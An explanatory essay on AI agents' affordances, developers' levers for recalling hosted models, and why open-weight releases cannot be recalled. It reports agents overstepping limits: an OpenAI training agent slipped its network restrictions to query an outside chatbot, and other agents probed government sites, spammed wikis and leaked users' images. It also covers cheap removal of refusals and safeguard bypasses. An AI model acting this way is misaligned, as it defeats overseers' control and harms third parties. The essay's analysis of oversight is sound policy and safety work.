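# Why the tools and freedoms given to open-weight AI agents cannot be taken back

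## What are an AI agent's affordances, and who controls them when the developer hosts the model?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps by acting on files, websites and other software. People use agents to write and repair programs, gather information from the web and test networks for security flaws. An agent's capabilities depend partly on the skill of its model and partly on its connections to the outside world. For example, a model that excels at programming can write a program but cannot run it without a tool for doing so.

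The core of the model is its *weights*, the numbers (hundreds of billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts until the output becomes useful. Whoever holds the weights can copy them like any other file. To produce output, a computer has to run them, a process called *inference*, which takes a lot of hardware for large models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even with the weights stored at reduced precision, at eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before the servers to hold them.

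OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keep the weights of their leading models private. Such models are called *closed-weight*. Customers send requests to an inference service that the developer controls, and the service sends back the output. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and the controls that come with hosting do not apply to those copies.

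A model outputs text, and ordinary software called a *scaffold* (or harness) turns that text into actions. The scaffold reads the output, carries out any action it contains, returns the result to the model and keeps the process going. An agent's *affordances* are what the scaffold and its surroundings let it do. They include tools, internet access, code execution, passwords and other credentials, memory, running time and sometimes the ability to start copies of itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that can write to other people because it has access to email infrastructure. Another system, which can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, can allocate computing resources to itself or widen its own privileges. An agent that has the skill for a task but lacks an affordance the task requires can't carry it out. When a task does require an affordance,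 the people in charge can still narrow it through permissions, for instance by letting an agent read a mailbox but not send from it.

Definitions of "affordances" vary somewhat. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) includes the model itself, along with its instructions, tools and memory, and reserves "capabilities" for actions such as running code. The *Playbook* places capability in the model and affordances in its surroundings. This division is more useful for questions of control, because different people may control the model and its surroundings.

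*Confinement* means deliberately limiting an agent's affordances. A common form is the sandbox, which OpenAI describes as an isolated virtual computer that executes the model's actions, with internet access switched off for some tasks. *Recall* means withdrawing a model, or one of its affordances, from its users.

### One task, step by step

Suppose that a small company wants an agent to find out why the payment page of its website fails, and to repair it. The company runs a scaffold on its own server and has an account with the developer of a closed-weight model. The work then goes round a loop:

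1. **On the customer's machine**, the scaffold assembles a request. It contains the instruction, a description of the tools on offer and a record of everything that has happened so far. The scaffold sends this to the developer's inference service.
2. **On machines that the developer controls**, the model processes the request and produces output, which includes a proposed action: open the server's error log. Nothing has happened to the website yet.
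3. **On the customer's machine again**, the scaffold checks the proposal against whatever rules the company has set (it may require a person to approve certain actions) and opens the log, using the company's own credentials.
4. The scaffold adds the contents of the log to the record and sends everything back as a new request.

The loop ends when the output contains a final answer instead of an action, when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or spending, or when somebody stops it.

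The developer in this example does not control the company's server. It cannot delete the tool that opens log files or cancel the company's passwords, and it did not choose the scaffold. But every step the agent takes requires inference on the developer's service, so a forty-step repair calls that service about forty times. Each time, the developer can inspect the request, refuse it or change the answer.

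Developers often have more control in their own products, where they run the scaffold and the tools as well as the model and can close a network connection or remove a tool directly. In other cases control is split, such as when a customer's scaffold calls a web search that the developer operates. A developer may also sell access through large cloud companies, which own the machines, but the developer still decides whether to serve the model.

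### The developer's levers

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for responding to incidents with advanced models, recommends that developers be able to quickly restrict some or all of a deployed model's functions, for some or all users. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that after release a host can monitor and rate-limit usage, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. These controls act at different points in the agent's loop.

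| Lever | Where it acts | Effect on a running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Before inference, when the request arrives | The next step never comes |
| Rate limit | Before inference, on the number or size of requests | The agent slows down; one account can run fewer copies at once |
| Filter | On the request, or on the output before it leaves | A single step fails, or a weaker model handles it |
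| Logging and monitoring | Alongside every pass | None at once; the record supports the other levers |
| Switching a tool off | Between output and action, where the developer runs the tool | The agent carries on without the tool |
| Replacing a version | Inside inference: new weights process the same requests | The agent carries on with altered behaviour |
| Withdrawing the model | Inference on that model ends | Every agent that depends on it stops |

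Filters give the developer the most fine-grained control, because they act on individual requests and outputs. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs for dangerous cybersecurity tasks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the service notifies a user whose request it blocks and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless. This makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through, but it also disrupts customers' legitimate work. OpenAI warned of similar disruption with Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that mistaken flags could slow,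 pause or stop long-running agent tasks, including some unrelated to security.

A developer that hosts the model can monitor more than transcripts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system inside OpenAI that inspects the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a fragment of text). The system passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool actions. OpenAI put the overhead at about 20% of the monitored inference. Only a party that runs the inference can monitor in this way, since the internal activity never reaches the customer. Anthropic relies partly on stored records to monitor customers' use of Fable 5, and it requires 30-day retention of customer data so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards.

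Developers mostly use these controls for routine product management, not to address danger. In OpenAI's *Model release notes*, one entry announces the removal of canvas, an editing tool, from two versions of GPT-5.5, and another gives the dates on which two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, leave ChatGPT. When Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans use up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week. Developers use the same controls in emergencies, and their routine use is one reason to expect them to work when needed quickly.

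Removing tools and banning users are less effective than they seem. A developer can remove a tool that it operates, but not one that runs on the customer's machine. It could refuse requests that contain tool descriptions, but a determined customer could then have the model write its actions as plain text for the scaffold to interpret. The developer can then only limit, filter or refuse the inference itself. The effectiveness of a ban depends on how well the developer knows who its customers are, since a banned user may come back under another name.

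### Two recalls in 2026

OpenAI withdrew an affordance from its own models in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have had no access to the live internet found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause became public on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) connected the pause to that behavior, but OpenAI's own report gives the 20 September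 incident as the reason.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. The word "internal" indicates that the pause applied to OpenAI's own research and not to customers' agents. It still counts as a recall here, because people who had been running these models with tools could no longer do so. A recall can also be partial, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted with internet access barred. Earlier in the summer, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused inference for research work that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It later restored code execution in a more limited form, assessing each workload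 before it resumed.

The September case also shows that a developer who can stop an agent may not do so in time. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause suspicious activity unless they could dismiss an alert within 30 minutes.

A government order led Anthropic to recall Fable 5 from the public. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company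 Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* notes that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Americans could still use the models under the directive, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said that the government's letter cited national security without details, and that it understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic held that this was routine defensive work. By its own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and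 every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in the result of those tests, and the government's reasoning is known mainly through Anthropic's account, so it remains unclear whether the order was proportionate.

The episode demonstrates much more clearly that a hosted model can be recalled. The technology site devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* describes how the developer Simon Willison logged one last successful call to the model before the service began returning errors, and how Vercel, a company that resells access to models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users. Access through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft ended as well. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*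 (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the controls had been lifted. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 18 days under the order, with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and also flags more harmless coding requests. Customers did not have to install anything for the change to take effect, and they could not keep the old arrangement.

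### What recall cannot reach

Stopping an agent does not undo what it did. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* reports that agents had posted spam on public wikis, which the sites then had to clean up, and that in at least 53 cases an agent had uploaded an image from a ChatGPT user's activity to an image-hosting site. OpenAI was still working to get the images taken down and, like anyone else, depended on other companies' cooperation to do so.

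Customers keep the outputs they saved before a model is recalled. A program that Fable 5 wrote for a customer on 10 June would have run just as well on 13 June, and a saved list of vulnerabilities or set of instructions would have been just as usable. Customers also kept their scaffolds, tools and credentials during the suspension, and could connect them to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, or to another company's model. How much a recall limits an agent therefore depends on what the customer can replace the model with.

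If someone stole the weights, the developer would lose all of these controls, because they act at its inference service and a thief with enough hardware would not need that service. The thief could run the model with any tools for as long as the hardware allowed, and the developer might not know. Hosting lowers the risk of theft but does not remove it, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that the interface customers use to send requests can also be used to steal information about the model.

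## What happens to those controls when the weights are published?

Suppose the company with the broken payment page replaces its closed-weight model with an open-weight one. It downloads the weights, a set of large files, and runs the model on a server it owns or rents. The loop is the same, but inference now happens on a machine the company controls, so the forty-step repair that used to call the developer's service about forty times no longer calls it at all.

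### The levers without a service

An account ban can't stop a company that runs the model itself, because a ban works by refusing requests and the company sends the developer none. Rate limits fail for the same reason, so the number of copies the company can run at once depends only on the hardware it has or can afford to rent.

A developer can publish its filters together with the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider this valuable but point out that anyone who has the model can easily disable the filters. The filters therefore help people who want to use them, such as a business that does not want its chatbot to embarrass it.

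A company that runs an open-weight model can still log its activity, but the developer does not see the log. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains that these models run on users' own computers without needing the internet, so their developers cannot monitor what people ask. OpenAI's method of inspecting a model's internal activity would also work on a downloaded copy, but the holder would have to choose to use it, and the developer would not see the results.

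If the company had relied on the developer's web search, the developer could still switch it off, but the company could connect the model to another. The developer can publish corrected weights, but the old files keep working until the company replaces them. The developer can also delete the download page, which stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect agents already running.

A weights file holds the numbers that make up the model. It has no list of permitted tools, no network setting and no time limit. Training affects how well a model uses tools and can make it less inclined to take certain actions, but the network determines whether a message can leave the machine, and the scaffold determines whether a command runs. When OpenAI restarted its training runs in October with internet access barred, it changed the machines around its models. A copy of the same weights held by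 someone else would have had whatever internet access its holder gave it. The limits on tools and network access were part of the service, so the published weights do not include them.

A developer could also publish a cautious scaffold, such as one that asks a person to approve each command. This would probably make a difference to people who keep the default settings, but anyone who has the weights can edit the scaffold or use a different one.

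Losing these controls matters even for a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues discuss, O'Brien and other researchers found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper along with the question. An agent with web search could look for such texts itself. The developer of a hosted model can respond by monitoring searches or refusing requests, but anyone with a downloaded copy can disable these defences. Casper and colleagues say that building safeguards that would survive tampering in this setting is an unsolved problem. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has directly tested whether a model without background knowledge searches as well as one that has it. Human novices search less well than experts, so keeping knowledge out of the weights may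 still help.

### Copies, refusals and fixes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall copies, keep refusals in place or make sure that fixes reach users. Solving one of these problems would not solve the others. For example, a model whose refusals nobody could remove would still be impossible to recall.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate how a developer loses the ability to recall a model once its weights are published. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted. External evaluations then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic (it agreed with and flattered users too readily) and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI later published gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from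 Hugging Face, a website that hosts and distributes AI models. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, though it could have stopped offering the files. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, but they see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

The comparison is not exact, since Casper and colleagues do not report any fault in gpt-oss-120b that called for a rollback. But it is useful because OpenAI released both models. The company had the staff and the willingness to reverse a bad release, and only the form of release determined whether it could.

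Unlike the other safeguards, refusals come with the weights. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and a fresh download will decline them too. But anyone who has the weights can alter them to remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that in independent tests, the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of retraining meant to defeat them, and even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. WXXI News counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face in 2026 whose refusals people had removed with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

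People also get around the refusals of hosted models, usually with cleverly worded prompts. The developer can then notice, add a filter and ban the account. Anthropic, for example, responded by adding a classifier to Fable 5. But once one skilled person has removed the refusals from an open-weight model and uploaded the result, anyone can download that version without knowing how to remove them.

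Fixes also fail to spread because holders have to install them. Some will decline for innocent reasons. A hospital that has tested its software with one version of a model may not want to test it again. Others will decline because they rely on the fault that the fix would close. Modified models make the problem worse because a fix to the original does not carry over to them. Each person who modified the model would have to repeat the work on the corrected version. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) puts the number of modified versions of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, at 113,000.

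Many users want a model that its developer cannot change. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened answers to requests that looked like work on frontier language models, without the user being told. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, developers found the disclosure within hours, and within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make such interventions visible. No developer can change a copy on someone else's server in this way. An agent running on a downloaded model would also have kept working on the evening of 12 June, when the US government's order took Fable 5 away from everyone. Casper and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with risks, trace the benefits of open weights as well as the risks to freedom from central control. They cite the independent safety research that became possible when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model.

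### Attempts to withdraw weights

Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw Fable 5, a model it said it had "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". AI Central reports that requests to the model were returning errors by 9:59 pm on the day of the order. Attempts to withdraw downloadable weights have been much less successful, even though they involved far fewer users.

The best-known attempt followed a leak. On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence, approving applicants case by case. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a BitTorrent link to the entire package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so no single company stores it. CyberScoop soon found the model easily available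 through various such links. Users also put it on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Meta then sent takedown requests. Vice quoted one that described a user's GitHub repository (a project's folder of files) as an unauthorised distribution of Meta's property, and found that repository offline. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. GitHub (2023) published another notice, dated 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the leak. Meta claimed that all or most copies of the reported repository infringed its rights to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The takedowns therefore worked on sites with an owner who could receive a notice and act on it. They could not reach the BitTorrent copies in the same way, because those files were on the computers of the people sharing them.

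Microsoft's attempt to withdraw a model in April 2024 was much faster. On 15 April its researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models. The company's rules required approval from an internal safety board first, according to the report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). Microsoft deleted the model a few hours after its release. In a statement that Android Authority reproduced, the developers said they had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a check for abusive or otherwise harmful output, and were completing it quickly.

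Microsoft deleted the model after a few hours, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Android Authority found that the project's own chat server had a link to a list of copies.

OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, even offered the withdrawn model as a service. It put WizardLM-2 online at almost the same time as Microsoft took it down, kept it available, and arranged its own toxicity test with a partner, Vijil. Across 9,900 prompts, the model scored 98.33, compared with 89.46 for the model on which Microsoft had built it (higher is better). This suggests that the release of WizardLM-2 did little harm by this measure, but it is modest evidence of safety because OctoAI was selling access and only 50 of the prompts were adversarial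 attacks. Microsoft had decided that the model should not be available until its own test was complete, but OctoAI could make the opposite decision without asking. OctoAI also observed that the withdrawal caused a surge of interest from people looking for a model they presumed to be toxic.

Microsoft has withdrawn models since then, though for different reasons. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the GitHub page for a family of speech models, records that on 25 August 2025 the company released a system that generates up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. On 5 September the company announced that people had used the system in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, and that it had removed the code. The recall was at most partial. The page no longer lists the larger version of the model, but it still links to the weights of a smaller one. A copy of the larger version was still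 on Hugging Face in May 2026, in a collection titled *vibevoice-models*. According to its description, Microsoft had published the original under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute it.

The most recent case, a small and little-known one, involves Microsoft's image generator Mage-Flow. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) reported on 22 July 2026 that Microsoft had released it, again under the MIT licence. The model later disappeared from Hugging Face. *Mage-Flow*, a page by the Hugging Face user M-vdBerg, offers an unmodified copy downloaded around 30 July, before the removal, but doesn't explain why the model was removed. VibeVoice and Mage-Flow generate speech and images and aren't built to run agents, but people can copy any weights file in the same way.

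### Is recall always impossible?

404 Media concluded that WizardLM-2 "effectively can never be removed from the internet", and this seems true of widely used models in general. Jordamøn reports that Qwen models had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026. The number of people with copies is smaller, since one user or automated system can download the same files many times, but even a small fraction of a billion is far more people than anyone could track down. Since September 2025, Alibaba has kept its most capable new models behind its own service, but the Qwen weights it released earlier are still in circulation.

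It is less obvious that recall must fail for a model that hardly anyone has downloaded. A simple model helps here. Suppose that *n* people hold a copy, and that each of them independently has a probability *p* of keeping it or passing it on after the developer asks for its deletion. The recall succeeds only if all of them comply, which has probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, the chance of success is about 90% with ten holders, 37% with a hundred, and 0.004% with a thousand. So a developer whose model has ten holders is in a much better position than one whose model has a thousand, even if both face the same problem in principle.

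The 1% figure is only an illustration and is probably too low for most public releases. Holders also do not decide independently, since news of a withdrawal can make people more eager to keep and share copies, as happened with WizardLM-2. A developer can lower *p* by choosing recipients carefully and binding them with a licence, but Meta did both with LLaMA and still lost control within a week.

However, the known cases are a biased sample. A developer who published the wrong file and deleted it ten minutes later, before anyone noticed, would have no reason to announce it. Some recalls of this kind have probably succeeded without being reported. The failures show that a few hours can be too long to recall a model that people are waiting for, but they are weak evidence about obscure models.

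Mage-Flow comes closer to the obscure case. M-vdBerg offers to delete the copy if anyone with rights to the material asks, so Microsoft could perhaps end public access to that copy with a single message. But it would not know whether other copies remained. Others may have downloaded the files during the week or so that they were available, and keeping a private copy leaves no trace. Public copies can also be hard to find because people can rename them. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", and Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. A developer may get back every copy of a public release, but it cannot confirm this or safely plan on it.

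If a model needs hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware to run, most people will use it through a company that hosts it, and they would lose access if every such company agreed to drop it. This could sharply reduce the number of users, though it would not recover any copies. It would depend on hosts cooperating, which OctoAI, for one, did not do in 2024, and on people not renting the hardware themselves. The effect would also tend to weaken over time, because storing a large model costs very little compared with running it, so someone who cannot afford to run it now can keep the files until the hardware gets cheaper.

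## What can others add to a released model that its developer never gave it?

An agent built on published weights can improve after release because people with a copy can write a better scaffold, connect more tools, train the model further, let it run for longer or run many copies together. The developer cannot limit these gains after publication and may never hear about them.

Security research provides an example. According to reports in 2026, the most advanced closed-weight models found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for decades. In *finding zero days with any model* (2026), published on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, Niels Provos argues that part of this ability lies in the scaffold. He built a workflow for finding vulnerabilities on top of his own open-source framework, IronCurtain, and ran it with two of Anthropic's commercial models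 and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. He says he reproduced the earlier findings and also discovered new *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

This suggests that a good scaffold can make up for part of an open-weight model's disadvantage. But it is unclear how much the scaffold contributed, since GLM 5.1 might have found some of the flaws with a much simpler one. Measuring the scaffold's contribution requires an experiment that keeps the model fixed and changes only the scaffold.

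### Same model, different scaffold

In the preprint *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on ordinary software work. They gave 642 tasks to three open-weight models: Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Inkling. In each task, an agent must change a real program to meet a written specification, and hidden tests then check the result.

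Each model worked in three scaffolds. One, mini-swe-agent, provides only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit. The table shows the percentage of all tasks that each combination of model and scaffold solved and, in brackets, how many of the 51 hardest it solved.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
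|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

The choice of scaffold hardly affected how often GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 succeeded. Over all the runs, it explained only 0.3% of the variance in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. It had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, so someone with a fixed amount of hardware could get roughly twice as much done with Pi. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern. With the model held fixed, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor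 of up to 40.

These results are a good reason to doubt that scaffolds always add a lot, but they don't refute Provos. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better one to help. Inkling had more room to improve, and its success on the hardest tasks ranged from 41% to 63%. Provos also designed his scaffold for one job, whereas Dan and colleagues compared general-purpose programming scaffolds. Dan and colleagues blocked internet access in every run, so their experiment cannot show what wider access would add.

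Other comparisons have found larger effects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of a set of software problems with one scaffold and 53.6% with another. Scores for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that spread comes from combining two models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 when it moved from a public scaffold to one made by its developer, xAI. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment by Starace, with five models and three scaffolds, in which the choice of scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web searches and other tools.

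One plausible explanation is that a scaffold helps most with tasks the model does badly. As models get better at ordinary programming, they need less help with it, and the differences shrink. If this is right, the largest gains will come on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and near-perfect scores on routine repairs are weak evidence about those gains. The explanation is tentative because public scaffolds differ in many ways at once and few experiments isolate the feature that matters. More features do not always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

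A scaffold can also affect how well a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) describes a test of four models on 156 cases about banking conduct, each in five scaffolds. The model qwen3.8-flash-next got 93.6% of cases right when the scaffold included a reviewer, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the scaffold made no measurable difference. The variation in the scaffold's effect between models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Still, the Qwen result suggests that a model that behaves well in its developer's scaffold may not do so in someone else's.

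### What the download already includes

Developers increasingly train models to work as agents, so the models people download already have much of the necessary skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* describes how the company simulated large numbers of situations that require tools and trained the model on the results. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that a later version could use tools reliably over 200 to 300 consecutive calls.

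Kimi K3, which followed in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model designed and checked a small computer chip in a single 48-hour autonomous run. In another example, it made more than 2,800 web searches and page fetches while producing a report on the chip industry. Moonshot chose these examples itself, so they show what K3 can do at its best, not how often it succeeds.

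Z.ai presented GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as a model for long tasks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides independent evidence that the ability to work with tools came with the weights. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. On ten tasks that required the model to develop software exploits step by step, with a limit of 300 turns, GLM-5.2 never refused to continue. It did refuse most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose.

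Moonshot's multi-agent system, Agent Swarm, lies partly in the weights and partly outside them. An *orchestrator* divides a task into parts and gives them to subagents, which work at the same time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on the model that introduced this system, explains how Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour which earns a reward. The reward had three parts:

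*r* = λ₁*r*_parallel + λ₂*r*_finish + *r*_perf

Here *r*_perf measures how well the whole task turned out. The term *r*_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, since it otherwise tends to do everything itself. But a model could collect that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so *r*_finish rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced the weightings λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only the quality of the result counted. The subagents did not learn during this training.

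According to Moonshot's own figures, the swarm scored 79.0% on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness in broad searches, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. It also cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5.

Anyone who downloads the K2.5 weights gets the model's skill at deciding when and how to divide a task. They still need software that starts a subagent when the orchestrator requests one, and machines to run the subagents. Moonshot supplies both in its own products, including Kimi Work, a desktop application that also provides dashboards and connections to a user's data. If Moonshot shut down Kimi Work, customers would lose those features. Someone with the weights would have to write or download replacement software, which is much easier than training a model to delegate.

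Unwanted tendencies come with the weights too. Moonshot warns that K3 can be too proactive and "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it encounters a small problem or an unclear instruction. It advises users who need firm boundaries to put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold sends to the model. Moonshot also warns that K3's output may become unstable if the scaffold does not send all of the model's earlier reasoning back to it, so a bad scaffold can also make a model less capable.

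### More tools, training, time and copies

A tool can add a lot even when the rest of the scaffold stays simple. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face includes results for five models on ZeroBench, a set of difficult questions about images. Without tools, the models scored between 17% and 23%. With the same weights, they scored between 34% and 46% when they could write and run Python programs.

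Further training changes the weights themselves. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, announced a few months after K3, as K3 with much more reinforcement learning. The score on Moonshot's own benchmark of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Moonshot did this training itself, but it started from weights that the public also had. An outsider would need a lot of hardware and a large collection of training tasks to do the same, since Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro across hundreds of subject areas. K3.1 Pro is therefore a better guide to what a rich company or a government could add than to what a hobbyist could. Smaller changes are far cheaper, as the thousands of models without refusals on Hugging Face show.

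Letting an agent run for longer has a less certain effect, because an agent on the wrong track can waste the extra time. The chip design took K3 two days, so a one-hour limit would have ruled it out. But in the experiment by Dan and colleagues, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful run with the same model and scaffold.

A holder can also make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

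1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 completed one long cybersecurity exercise once in ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10%, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success, and thirty would give about 96%. But one success in ten is very weak evidence for that rate, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to around 45%. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, and a real target may notice the early failures and respond. Repetition works best when failure has few consequences and success is easy to recognise. The number of attempts depends on the holder's hardware, because there is no developer to set a rate limit.

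This is a serious limit for the largest models. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors used for AI. Most people cannot afford one such system, let alone enough for hundreds of agents. *Mingbird*, by contrast, presents a scaffold for models with two and four billion parameters that run locally on Windows computers. These models are far less capable than K3, but a person can run them without renting anything, and a better scaffold lets them do more on the same machine.

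### Free scaffolds

People who download a model can use a free scaffold instead of writing their own. One of these, mini-swe-agent, is a 100-line program according to its makers, yet Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the software tasks with it. Other free scaffolds offer much broader access. Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili* describes Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that can operate a computer's command line and connect to messaging services. It has a mode called "Yolo" in which it acts without asking its operator for permission.

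The risk of this setting depends on the access that the user grants. It may be a reasonable convenience for an agent that tidies files on a spare laptop, but on a machine that holds company passwords it would let a mistaken or malicious action go through unchecked.

A scaffold's author can't reliably recall it either. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the security company ThreatBook discontinued a free AI tool for testing networks after attackers abused it. Copies that other people had made remained accessible and could be developed further. Even a complete recall would have had a limited effect, since users could have moved their models to another scaffold.

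### Incidents and what they prove

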